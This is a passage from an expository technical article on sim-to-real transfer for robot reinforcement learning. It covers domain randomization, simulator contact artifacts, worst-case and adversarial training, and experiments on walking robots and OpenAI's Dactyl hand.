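bias = E[ max over π of (1/n) Σ J(π, ξᵢ) ] − max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ]

The left-hand term is the best score any policy achieves on a sample of n draws, averaged over many such samples. The right-hand term is the best score any policy achieves over the whole distribution. The bias is never negative, because the policy that is best overall is also a candidate on every sample, so the best policy on that sample must score at least as well on it. The three researchers also prove that the bias doesn't grow as n increases.

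Their training method uses the idea to decide when to stop. It trains a candidate policy on some draws and several reference policies on fresh ones. If the references beat the candidate by too much on the fresh draws, it starts again with more draws.

They tested the method on two machines, one that tilts a plate to center a ball and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained with fixed parameters solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomization mostly worked on the real machines.

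Transfer improved greatly, but probably not because randomization removed contact exploits. The simulators solved equations of motion written for these two machines and had no general contact solver, so there were no friction pyramids or overlap kicks to exploit. The researchers suspect that a wrong friction value caused the failures with the ball.

The bias also compares a sample with more draws from the same distribution. It can't reveal an exploit that earns 12 at every draw, because further draws would also earn 12. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the distribution covers the real system, which nobody can guarantee.

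### Policies that can tell which simulator they are in

The exploit described so far is a gait that stays the same at every friction value. But many policies can remember earlier parts of the episode, often because they use a recurrent neural network. Such a policy can take a few ordinary steps, detect how much its feet slip, and choose a gait accordingly.

If it uses the exploit only when friction is between 0.7 and 0.8 and walks soundly otherwise, it earns 12 × 1/6 + 8 × 5/6 = 8.67, ignoring the cost of the first few steps. That beats the sound gait, so training now favors a policy that still contains the exploit. (Work on OpenAI's robot hand, discussed later, gives evidence that a policy's memory can encode physical parameters.)

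This kind of exploit would be hard to catch on the robot, because the policy would walk normally on most floors and switch to the bad gait only where the slipping resembled the slipping inside the window. A few successful trials on one laboratory floor wouldn't rule it out.

But the gain over the sound gait is only 0.67, and it shrinks as the window shrinks. If identifying the friction takes away more than that, perhaps because the first steps have to be slow, using the sound gait alone is again better.

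### What varying parameters leaves in place

Randomizing a parameter doesn't change the contact law that uses it. In an engine with a four-sided friction pyramid, a robot that pushes off on the diagonal gets 41% too much grip, whatever friction coefficient the training program draws.

Changing the friction coefficient also changes the size of the gap that MuJoCo and Drake leave under sliding contacts. In the earlier example, raising the coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0 widens the gap from 4 to 10 millimeters, but no realistic coefficient closes it.

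To follow Jakobi's method here, the developer would have to vary the artifact itself. With the pyramid, the developer could turn the friction axes by a random angle in each episode. Grip in any given direction would then be about 12% too high on average, and a policy without memory couldn't aim for the diagonal. With the gap, the developer could vary the time step.

This doesn't seem to be common practice. The review by Muratore and colleagues lists the quantities developers typically vary, including the inertia and shape of bodies, friction and contact parameters, delays, motor efficiency and sensor noise. Most of these are physical quantities that belong to Jakobi's base set. Time steps and the direction of friction axes aren't on the list.

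Wider ranges don't fix this, and they can remove good behaviors. Suppose a precise but physically sound gait scores 10 when the friction coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.8, and 4 otherwise. If the real floor's coefficient is 0.7, this is the best gait. But it averages only 6 over 0.4 to 1.0, which is worse than the plainer gait that scores 8 everywhere. Averaging penalizes any sensitivity to the varied parameters, whether it comes from an artifact or from real physics.

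With too much variation, training may not produce any good policy. When Jakobi tried to evolve a controller for the triangle-seeking robot using the kind of network his colleagues had used on the physical robot, repeated runs produced no reliable controller, and he had to switch to a different kind of network. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization addresses this problem by widening each range in stages and measuring how far the return drops.

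### Training for the worst cases

Training for average return can preserve an exploit that works often enough. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) instead trains on the parameter settings where the policy does worst. Each round, it draws 240 settings, runs one episode with each, and updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring episodes, for instance the bottom tenth. This trains the policy to raise its average return over the worst tenth of draws, which is a milder goal than raising the single worst result.

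In the friction example, an exploit whose window covers nine tenths of the draws easily wins on the overall average but earns only 2 in the worst tenth. To beat the sound gait there, its window would have to cover more than 96% of the draws, compared with 60% under plain averaging. The example's behaviors compare as follows:

| Behavior | Average over all draws | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
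| Sound gait | 8 | 8 |
| Precise sound gait that works in a third of draws | 6 | 4 |
| Exploit with a window of one sixth | 3.67 | 2 |
| Exploit with a window of nine tenths | 11 | 2 |
| Policy with memory that exploits only inside a window of one sixth | 8.67 | 8 |
| Exploit of an artifact present in every draw | 12 | 12 |

Training on the worst tenth of draws removes the advantage of the policy with memory but doesn't penalize it, so that policy scores the same as the sound gait. This training has no effect on the exploit that works in every draw.

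Rajeswaran and colleagues tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. A policy trained with one fixed setting earned an average return of 1,710 across the test settings and a 10th-percentile return of 414. Training for the average return across varied settings raised these figures to 3,224 and 1,354. Focusing on the worst tenth of episodes instead gave 3,063 and 2,848, which doubled the 10th-percentile return but lowered the average by about 5%. Focusing on the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable, so they trained on all episodes first and switched halfway through.

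They also tested errors in a parameter that training never varied. They kept the torso mass at 6 during training, varied the other three parameters, and then tested the policy at other masses. It worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had varied the mass too. Randomization can therefore give some protection against errors that the developer didn't include. An exploit that works only under narrow conditions might disappear because varying friction disrupts it, even if it depends on some other error. But the error here was still in a parameter's value, so this result is little evidence about whether randomization protects against a wrong contact law.

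Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can list every difference between a simulation and reality. They represent the differences as extra forces instead. For example, higher friction amounts to an additional force at the foot against the direction of motion. A second learner, the adversary, applies such forces to the simulated robot and earns the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between the two learners, with the goal

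max over π of min over α of J(π, α)

where α is the adversary's policy. On a hopper, the adversary learned to push the foot horizontally to impede the robot while it was in the air. While the foot was on the ground, the adversary counteracted gravity, which reduces friction.

An adversary could in principle defeat an exploit that no one has noticed. If a phantom force carries a robot forward, the adversary gains by pushing back at the right moment. But some artifacts are too strong for an adversary to cancel safely. If an engine separates a 3 kg foot from the floor at 2.5 meters per second within one 4-millisecond step, as in the overlap example earlier, it applies a force of about 1,900 newtons, more than six times the weight of a 30 kg robot. An adversary that could cancel this force could also knock the robot over at will, and Pinto and colleagues warn that an overly strong adversary stops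 the policy from learning the task. Adversarial training might even encourage some exploits, since extra grip on the diagonal would help a robot brace against pushes.

The adversary also has to learn. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that a purely random adversary turns the problem back into ordinary maximization and yields a less robust policy. Researchers are still developing the approach, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses the same max–min goal.

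Pinto and colleagues changed mass and friction after training and found that their policies usually earned more reward than ordinary ones. But they trained and tested in MuJoCo, as did Rajeswaran and colleagues, so a policy that exploited MuJoCo's creep or its gap under sliding contacts could have passed these tests and been counted as robust.

### When randomization is provably enough

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, derived conditions that guarantee randomized training works. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one for each parameter setting, and assume that the real world is one of them. Training finds the policy, which may use memory, with the highest average return over the set. They compare this policy's return over H steps in the real world with that of the best policy for that world.

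In the worst case, the shortfall grows in proportion to the run length H, so the policy keeps losing reward at a constant rate. For a finite set of worlds, Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows no faster than roughly √H, and that no policy can do better in general. At that rate, a run 100 times as long has about ten times the shortfall, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the shortfall grows only like the cube of log H.

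The proof for clearly different worlds uses a hypothetical policy that tries informative actions, rules out the worlds that don't fit what happens, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. The trained policy can't do much worse than this policy, because the trained policy has the best average performance across the worlds. The argument requires memory, because a policy without it can't use what it has learned about the world it is in.

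The guarantee requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. A walking robot that can't stand up after a fall doesn't meet this condition, so its shortfall can again grow in proportion to H. Continuous ranges, such as friction from 0.4 to 1.0, contain infinitely many worlds. For these, the guarantee also requires some chance of drawing a world close to the real one, and a policy that performs similarly in nearby worlds. The main part of the bound is inversely proportional to that chance. If widening the ranges reduces the share of draws that resemble reality from 10% to 1%, the guarantee becomes about ten times weaker.

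These theorems also assume a training process that finds the best policy for the whole set. Actual learning algorithms may settle on an exploit they found early, even when a sound gait would receive a higher reward.

Contact artifacts undermine the assumption that the real world is in the set of simulated worlds. If an engine gives extra grip on the diagonal at every parameter setting, every simulated world has the artifact. A policy that looks for the best-fitting world will settle on a wrong one, and the theorems no longer guarantee its performance. The policy with memory in the friction example follows the strategy in the proof. It identifies the floor and then uses the best gait for it, which would be correct if the odd gait worked better on some real floors. To add a world without the artifact, the developer has to change the contact law, for instance by correcting it or by averaging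 over several engines.

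## What did randomization change in the gaits of walking robots?

Several teams have trained walking policies with and without dynamics randomization and compared them on a robot. Randomized policies often stay upright longer, especially when the simulator models the motors, delays or robot's balance incorrectly, and they tend to move more slowly. None of the teams fixed an artifact in the simulated contact and reran a failed gait. Their experiments therefore show which gaits failed on hardware, and sometimes why, but don't show that any failed gait was exploiting errors in the simulated contact.

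### Better motors and a faster gait on the Minitaur

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, in PyBullet. They rewarded forward distance and penalized energy use. With PyBullet's standard motor model and no delays, the simulated robot learned a slow walk. The real Minitaur fell as soon as it ran the same policy.

Much of the trouble came from the motors. Bullet's standard motor applies whatever torque satisfies its control equation at the end of the time step, whereas a real motor controller can only react to the error it measures now. Strong settings that are stable in Bullet can therefore make a real leg oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced the standard motor with the equations of an electric one:

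τ = K·I

I = (V − K·ω)/R

Here τ is the torque, I is the current, V is the supplied voltage, ω is the motor's speed, and K and R are constants from its data sheet. A motor that is already spinning fast can produce less additional torque. Even with this model, controllers that worked in simulation often made the real robot sink down or fail to lift its feet, because real torque levels off at high currents. The researchers added a measured curve of torque against current to correct this. They also added the delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds between a command from the policy and the sensor reading of its effect, which Bullet treats as zero.

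After these corrections, most training runs produced a gallop instead of a walk. The gallop reached 1.34 meters per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. Tan and colleagues suspect that Bullet's standard motors were too heavily damped for agile motion. If so, the simulator's error had kept training from finding a good gait, rather than rewarding one that worked only in simulation. Correcting that error, not randomization, would then be what made the gallop possible.

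To measure what each technique contributed, they switched to trotting. They supplied the basic rhythm and let the policy adjust it by up to 0.25 radians. For each training method, they trained 100 controllers, picked the three with the highest simulated return, and ran each three times on the robot. Some training included random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons, each lasting 0.06 seconds, about once every 1.2 seconds. Controllers trained in the standard simulator, with or without pushes, scored well in simulation and badly on the robot. Controllers trained in the corrected simulator with pushes did about equally well in both. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made the controllers fail on the robot.

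Randomization helped once Tan and colleagues had corrected the simulator. They varied mass, inertia, motor strength, battery voltage, delay, foot friction and other quantities. The effects resembled those of the pushes, so they reported the two together. The best results came from combining randomization with a policy that received only four sensor readings, all about the body's tilt. With this combination, the robot trotted more than three meters without falling in all nine runs. Policies that also received the eight motor angles did better in simulation but worse on the robot, probably because the robot produced combinations of readings that had not come up in training.

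Picking the top three of 100 controllers by simulated return should favor any exploits that exist. Nine successes out of nine suggest that exploits were not common among the best trots, although the prescribed rhythm gave the controllers little opportunity to exploit the simulator. The failures seem to have come from the motors and the delay. Tan and colleagues did not run the correction test for a motor error, which would have meant rerunning the failed controllers in the corrected simulator. They also did not trace any failure to contact.

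### Two opposite results on the Laikago

In *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020), Peng, Coumans and colleagues trained Unitree's Laikago, a larger four-legged robot, in PyBullet to copy recordings of a dog and motions drawn by animators. For each skill and training method, they tested three policies on the robot, with five runs each. Policies trained without randomization failed at most of the skills. Randomized policies could step in place and sidestep, but they tended to fall when copying the dog's pacing (in which the two legs on one side swing together) or spinning.

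In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained the same model of robot without randomization, and the physical robot walked, trotted and paced with no further training. They used Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator and gave the policy a rough reference motion to follow for each gait.

They then measured how much disturbance the policies could take while staying upright for ten seconds. Trotting tolerated an extra 9 kg and a 17-millisecond delay in simulation, and 10 kg and 16 milliseconds on the robot. Pacing tolerated an extra 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg on the robot. The simulated robot could trot up an 11-degree slope and pace up a 13-degree one, but the real robot managed only 4 degrees with either gait.

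A physics engine with too much grip could produce a difference like that, but slipping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a robot needs a friction coefficient of only 0.23 to stand on a 13-degree slope without sliding. Xie and colleagues didn't test robustness to friction, because they hadn't found friction to be a significant problem for transfer. They ran only one policy per gait on the hardware, to avoid damaging it.

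Why did their robot walk when the earlier one fell? They suspected two design choices. In both projects the policy outputs target angles for the joints, and a simple controller turns each target into a torque:

τ = k_p(target angle − actual angle) − k_d(joint speed)

Peng and colleagues had set the stiffness k_p to 220, while Xie and colleagues used 40. Before damping, an error of 0.1 radians therefore produces a torque of 22 newton-meters at the higher stiffness and 4 at the lower. The policies of Xie and colleagues also received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier policies did not.

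Xie and colleagues changed one choice at a time and trained each version with and without randomization. (They used a stiffness of 160 because higher values could make the robot unstable.) The randomization covered mass, inertia, stiffness and delays of up to 20 milliseconds. The figures below are the largest disturbances the policies survived in simulation, averaged over three policies:

| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Uphill slope (degrees) | On the robot |
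|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 | 17 | 43 | 13 | success |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 | 12 | 22 | 4 | failure |
| Pace, no velocity estimate, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | 4 | failure |
| Trot, original design | 9 | 17 | 50 | 11 | success |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 | 17 | 18 | 10 | failure |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 | 12 | failure |

Randomization made the policies much more tolerant of delay, but both designs still failed. It also roughly halved the average extra mass they could carry, even though mass was one of the things it varied. The stiff trot's figure of 18 kg is very uncertain because its three policies differed widely.

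Without a velocity estimate, the real robot couldn't control its sideways drift and often fell over sideways. Training with sideways pushes didn't help. In the stiff trot, the robot sometimes kicked a foot backward when it should have been carrying weight, because the foot hadn't yet reached the ground. Xie and colleagues blamed the stiffness, because a stiff leg keeps driving toward its target angle when a foot lands early or late, whereas a soft leg gives way. The simulator's contact timing might also have been wrong, but they didn't alter it to find out.

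Randomizing delay alone worked better than randomizing everything. Training with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds raised the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. The extra tolerance was of no use to the Laikago, whose delay is under 4 milliseconds, but it probably would have helped the Minitaur, whose delay is 15 to 19 milliseconds.

These experiments are good evidence that design choices caused many of the earlier failures. They don't fully explain the disagreement between the two projects, which also used different physics engines and motions. Neither team ran the other's policies in its own simulator, so a difference in contact physics could have contributed to the disagreement.

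Peng and colleagues got the harder skills to work more consistently by adapting the policies on the robot. During training, a second network compressed each episode's physics parameters into a short code and passed it to the policy as an extra input. They then ran about 50 trials on the robot, each lasting 5 to 10 seconds, to search for the code that earned the highest return. The search ranked codes only by return, even if they described the robot's physics incorrectly. A behavior that depended on a simulator artifact would score badly on the robot, so the search would move away from it. This could filter out exploits, but Peng and colleagues did not check whether their policies contained any.

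They also limited how much information the code could carry about the exact physics. Without this limit, a policy can tailor its behavior to the details of each simulated setting, much like the policy with memory that used an exploit only inside its friction window. Policies trained with the limit generally did better on new physics, before and after adaptation.

### Motor delays on ANYmal, a shifted center of mass on Cassie

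Each of ANYmal's joints contains a motor, gears and a spring, and nobody had an accurate equation for the whole assembly. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) recorded the real joints for less than four minutes and trained a small neural network to predict torque from recent position errors and speeds. On data from walking policies, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-meters, compared with 5.74 for a model of ideal motors. They used the network as the motor model in their simulator.

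The resulting policy walked for five minutes without falling. A policy trained for high speed reached 1.58 meters per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, 25% above ANYmal's previous record. For comparison, Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with ideal motors and another with a conventional motor model they had tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the robot without falling. The robot's limbs shook violently, which the researchers attributed to delays that neither motor model captured.

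All three policies went through the same training procedure, which randomized the links' masses by up to 15% and joint positions by up to 2 centimeters. So varying the body didn't make up for errors in the simulated motors. All three also used the same contact solver, so contact errors alone can't explain why one policy walked and two fell.

The clearest success for randomization comes from Cassie, a two-legged robot about the size of a person. Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, trained ten policies with memory under each condition, using a different random seed for each. They cut off the hardware runs at 40 seconds:

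| Policies | Lasted 40 seconds on the robot | Average time walking |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, randomized | 10 of 10 | 40 s |
| With memory, not randomized | 2 of 10 | 11.7 s |
| Without memory, not randomized | 1 of 10 | 12.3 s |

The difference between ten out of ten and two out of ten is too large to be luck. (Randomized policies without memory shook so badly that the researchers didn't risk the robot on them.)

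Part of this looks like exploitation of the simulator. Without randomization, policies with memory earned much higher rewards in simulation than memoryless policies but did no better on the robot. Siekmann and colleagues concluded that memory had let the policies overfit the simulator's physics.

However, the falls on the robot have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve contact. The researchers believe the real Cassie's center of mass is in a different place from the simulated one's, and they varied the pelvis's center of mass over 31 centimeters from front to back. They also randomized masses and joint damping, but no contact settings. In simulation, they tested the policies under ten random draws of these parameters. The policies with memory that were trained without randomization lasted the full 40 seconds in five of the draws but fell within two seconds, on average, in four others.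 Changes to mass, center of mass and damping were therefore enough to make them fall, even with the contact physics unchanged. Some of these policies may still have exploited contact, but that isn't needed to explain the falls on the robot.

The same experiments show that a walking policy's memory can hold information about physics. Siekmann and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the pelvis's center of mass from the memory. Its average error was 31% for policies trained with randomization and 62% for those trained without it. Randomization made no such difference for most of the other parameters. A policy that exploits the simulator only under certain physical conditions would need this kind of information.

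Other work on Cassie gives mixed evidence about the need for randomization. The policies in *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019) walked on the robot in several styles and at several speeds without dynamics randomization. The researchers trained them by repeatedly distilling and retraining earlier policies, which may have removed fragile gaits. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) did randomize in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots*, and their controller walked more robustly than traditional controllers and earlier learned ones.

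Running and jumping seem to need more randomization than walking. Cassie's legs contain leaf springs, which bend a lot on takeoff and landing. *Robust and Versatile Bipedal Jumping Control through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that randomizing the springs' stiffness and the motors was important for getting jumps to work on the robot. The training raised joint damping to as much as four times its normal value, to imitate aging motors. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) likewise calls a 20% variation in spring stiffness important, especially for running and jumping. The researchers didn't know the exact properties of the springs and motors, and neither paper attributes the difficulty to false contact forces.

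### Random torques instead of random parameters

In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) added random torques to the joints instead of choosing a range for every parameter, which left only two numbers to tune. In half of the simulated robots, the added torque changed at every control step, which imitates delays and uneven motor response. In the other half, it stayed constant for a whole episode, which imitates a payload or a badly calibrated joint.

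They trained ANYmal C, a later version of ANYmal, in Isaac Gym and compared the methods on simulated stairs in RaiSim. Their method often performed about as well as the standard combination of a learned motor model and extensive randomization, and sometimes better. It then worked on a real ANYmal C over rough outdoor ground and on the smaller Unitree A1, which recovered after slipping on wet ground. They tested only their own method's policies on real robots, so they compared it with the alternatives only in simulation.

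This is compatible with the finding that ANYmal can't take a step without an accurate motor model, because the two studies randomized different things. Hwangbo and colleagues randomized masses and positions, while their comparison policies had the wrong motor torques. Campanaro and colleagues randomized the torques. Random joint torques are a direct way to stop a policy from relying on exact motor behavior, but we can learn little from them about whether it relies on exact contact behavior.

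Randomization can also create a strange gait. In an early version of the method, Campanaro and colleagues applied random forces to the robot's body as well. When these forces exceeded 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram, and were combined with small random torques, training settled on pronking, in which the robot jumps with all four legs at once. Pronking resisted pushes well but wasted energy, and the researchers judged it unsuitable for the real robot. It was a sensible response to the training conditions, and nothing suggests that it depended on a simulator artifact. Someone comparing gaits by eye might still have thought that randomization had introduced an exploit.

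### What the extra caution costs

Xie and colleagues measured how much randomization slowed a robot's trot. The trot reached 1.1 meters per second without randomization and 0.9 with it, both in simulation and on the robot. If the unrandomized policy had gained its extra speed from an exploit that worked only in simulation, it would have been slower on the robot than in simulation. The speeds matched, so randomization reduced the robot's real speed by 18%.

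The Minitaur showed the same trade-off in simulation. When Tan and colleagues varied one parameter at a time, randomized controllers had more consistent returns but a lower average. Controllers trained without randomization had higher returns when the robot's inertia matched the value used in training, but their returns could drop sharply when it didn't. The researchers advise using randomization only where needed.

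The caution can help on rough ground. In *Dynamics and Domain Randomized Gait Modulation with Bezier Curves*, Rahme, Abraham and colleagues (2020) trained policies to adjust the steps of a small hobby-grade quadruped, and randomized its masses, foot friction and terrain. The randomized policy earned less reward in training, but in 1,000 simulated trials on new terrain, it traveled at least 90 meters in 146, compared with 27 for the unrandomized policy. It fell about as often, and was still upright at the end of 305 trials, compared with 327. The unrandomized policy had trained on a single terrain, so the longer distances may come more from training on varied terrain than from randomizing mass and friction. On the real robot, Rahme and colleagues reported comparisons only with a fixed, hand-tuned gait, so their hardware tests don't measure what randomization added.

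By 2026, some humanoid developers opposed heavy randomization. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that excessive randomization makes policies overly cautious. They write that measuring the robot more carefully has replaced the practice. As an example of what careful modeling can achieve, they cite Miller and colleagues (2025), who optimized the simulation parameters for the four-legged robot Spot.

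The paper does not compare policies trained with and without randomization. For its claim about caution, it cites *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, which also recommends randomizing springs and motors. Some researchers still use random disturbances, as in the 2026 humanoid paper on torque perturbations mentioned at the start.

Morgenstein and colleagues argue that the stiffness a joint needs to hold the robot up grows in proportion to the robot's mass times its height. If every dimension grows by a factor c, mass grows by c³, so the required stiffness grows by c⁴, while motor torque grows only by about c³. A robot twice as tall therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has only about 8 times the torque. Early in training, a policy tries random joint targets, and with stiff joints these quickly hit the torque limits, so the policy learns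 little. Soft joints make learning easier but transfer badly on a heavy humanoid, so the soft joints that worked for the Laikago may not be an option for large humanoids.

One approach trains two policies in sequence. The first learns the motion in an idealized simulator with soft joints and no delay, joint friction or torque limits. The second learns to imitate that motion in a carefully measured MuJoCo model of the robot. This method produced a walking policy that ran on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. The first policy has more freedom to find impossible motions, but the second has to reproduce its motion with realistic motors. The paper doesn't examine whether any false contact forces remained after the second stage.

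### Few of these experiments varied contact

Most of the randomization in these studies couldn't have targeted a contact exploit, because it didn't vary the contact settings. Xie et al., Siekmann et al. and Campanaro et al. kept those settings fixed in training. Tan et al. varied the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25 but left Bullet's other contact settings at their defaults because they are hard to measure. Peng et al. and Rahme et al. also varied friction in PyBullet. As explained in the last section, changing the coefficient doesn't remove the extra diagonal grip of a friction pyramid.

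Hwangbo and colleagues ran into a contact artifact while training ANYmal to get up after a fall, which involves many contacts at once, and they dealt with it by hand. When they started episodes from random poses, parts of the robot often overlapped and the simulated motion became unrealistic. So they dropped the simulated robot from one meter, let it settle for 1.2 seconds, and started the episode from the resulting pose. They also varied the sizes and positions of the robot's collision shapes, discarding any combination that made them collide unrealistically. The trained policy got the real robot up from all nine poses they tried. This shows that a developer can prevent an artifact without randomizing it, but it doesn't show that any policy had learned to exploit the overlaps.

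The nearest thing to a test with different contact physics is a simulation study of the Laikago by Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*. They trained policies on a rigid floor and tested them on a rubbery one that deforms and a soft one that the feet sink into. One group of policies had no randomization, and another had the dynamics randomization that Peng and colleagues used. For a third group, the researchers varied the lengths of the leg segments by up to 50%, even though anyone can measure those exactly. These are the returns of the best of three policies in each group:

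| Test | No randomization | Dynamics randomized | Leg lengths randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 9,458 | 8,346 | 9,141 |
| Half power in one leg | 597 | 8,010 | 7,463 |
| Deformable floor | 1,636 | 1,122 | 5,795 |
| Soft floor | 1,368 | 508 | 7,305 |

Dynamics randomization helped a lot with the weak leg but worsened performance on both floors. Tolerance of wrong masses and motors evidently didn't carry over to ground that behaved differently. Varying the leg lengths improved performance on the floors and reduced the return under training conditions by only 3%, compared with 12% for dynamics randomization. Exarchos and colleagues suggest that leg length affects almost every term in the equations of motion, including the contact forces, so training covers a wider range of situations. They haven't tested that explanation. Failure on a soft floor also doesn't show that a gait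 exploited a simulator error, because a sound gait for hard ground can fail in mud.

Looking at a gait also isn't enough to tell whether it exploits the simulator. ANYmal's high-speed gait has long, uneven phases with all feet off the ground, which Hwangbo and colleagues say is uncommon in nature, yet the real robot ran almost as fast as the simulated one. One of the animated motions that Peng and colleagues used has the robot travel backward while stepping as if walking forward. Their policies instead kept the feet on the ground and shuffled backward. A policy that exploited creeping contacts in the simulator might look the same, but the real Laikago could shuffle too.

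## What did randomization change in OpenAI's robot hand?

Errors in simulated contact should matter more for a hand turning an object than for a walking robot. The hand touches the object almost constantly and at several points, while a walking robot touches the ground only with its feet and only for part of each step. The best-known experiments with hands come from OpenAI, which trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019. OpenAI also trained policies with parts of the randomization switched off and ran them on the real hand.

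### The task and the simulated hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the first system, Dactyl. A block lies on the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The policy has to turn the block to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a random target orientation, and then it gets a new target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets. The score is the number of targets reached.

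Cameras track the fingertips and the block, and every 80 milliseconds the policy chooses how far to move the joints. In training, it received a reward for turning the block toward the target, a bonus of 5 for reaching the target, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

The MuJoCo model applied torque directly to the hand's joints, whereas the real motors pull on tendons. It also treated the fingertips as rigid, though real ones deform under pressure. The researchers fitted 264 of the model's parameters to a few minutes of recordings in which each finger moved in and out. These parameters all describe joints and motors, so the fitting couldn't correct errors in how the model simulated contact between a fingertip and the block.

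They then varied the following quantities from episode to episode:

| Quantity | Variation |
|---|---|
| Block dimensions | 0.95 to 1.05 times normal |
| Masses of block and hand segments | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Motor gain | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Joint limits | random shift, standard deviation 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | random shift, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² |

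OpenAI also added effects that the basic model left out, including slack in the joints (backlash), an 80-millisecond delay on about half of the motors, noise in the commands, brief losses of the tracking markers, and small random pushes on the block.

Friction is the only contact property in the table, but the researchers also varied the physics time step, which affects contact indirectly. Each step lasted 8 milliseconds plus a random extra that averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. The gap that MuJoCo leaves under sliding contacts grows with the time step, so varying the step also varied this simulator artifact, as Jakobi recommended. But the average step differed by less than 10% between episodes, which is too little to stop a policy from relying on the gap.

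### What each group of randomizations contributed

To find out which randomizations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies and ran each ten times on the hand. They interleaved the trials so that wear on the hand would affect all five policies equally.

| Training | Median targets reached | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
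| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| No unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

The fully randomized policy scored anywhere from 1 to 50 in individual trials, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance. (When the policy used ordinary cameras to locate the block, leaving out observation noise had a larger effect, lowering the median from 11.5 to 3.5.) The drop from 13 to 2 or 0 is too large to be explained by a few unlucky trials. But each row represents a single trained policy, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

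Randomization made training take much longer. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) to learn the task without randomization, and about 100 years (50 hours) with all randomizations.

This is strong evidence that randomization improved transfer, but much weaker evidence about contact exploits. The policy trained without unmodeled effects still experienced varied friction, masses and motor gains, yet its median was only 2. Leaving out backlash, delays and similar effects was therefore enough to make transfer poor, whether or not the policy exploited contact. The physics randomizations also combined friction with motor gain, joint damping and several other quantities, so the drop from 13 to 2 without them could come entirely from motors and joints.

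Two more simulations, neither of which the researchers report, would have helped separate these causes. The first would run the unrandomized policy in MuJoCo with the backlash and delays switched on. If the policy scored close to zero there too, its failure on the real hand could be explained without a contact exploit. The second would rerun the policy with a much shorter physics step to see whether its score depended on artifacts that shrink with the time step.

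Even with full randomization, the median fell from 50 in simulation to 13 on the physical hand. The most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted downward. When the researchers locked that wrist joint and retrained, the median on the physical hand rose to 28.5. In other trials, an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. That failure came from the missing detail, not from a false force that the policy had learned to use.

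### Human-like grasps and a sphere

Supporters of randomization often argue that it produces natural-looking behavior. Andrychowicz and colleagues identify six human grasp types in their policies' behavior, from a pinch between two fingertips to a power grasp with the whole hand. The policies learned these grasps without human demonstrations or any reward for resembling people. For precise grasps, the policies tended to use the little finger where a person would use the index or middle finger, probably because the Shadow hand's little finger has an extra joint.

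The hand used these grasps in reality as well as in simulation, so they can't depend entirely on a simulator artifact. But the researchers don't list the grasps that the unrandomized policies used. Those policies may have used strange grips that worked only in MuJoCo, or the same six grasps with worse timing. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from the grasps that randomization removed anything. Locking the wrist also made many of the grasps appear more often, so their frequency depended on more than randomization.

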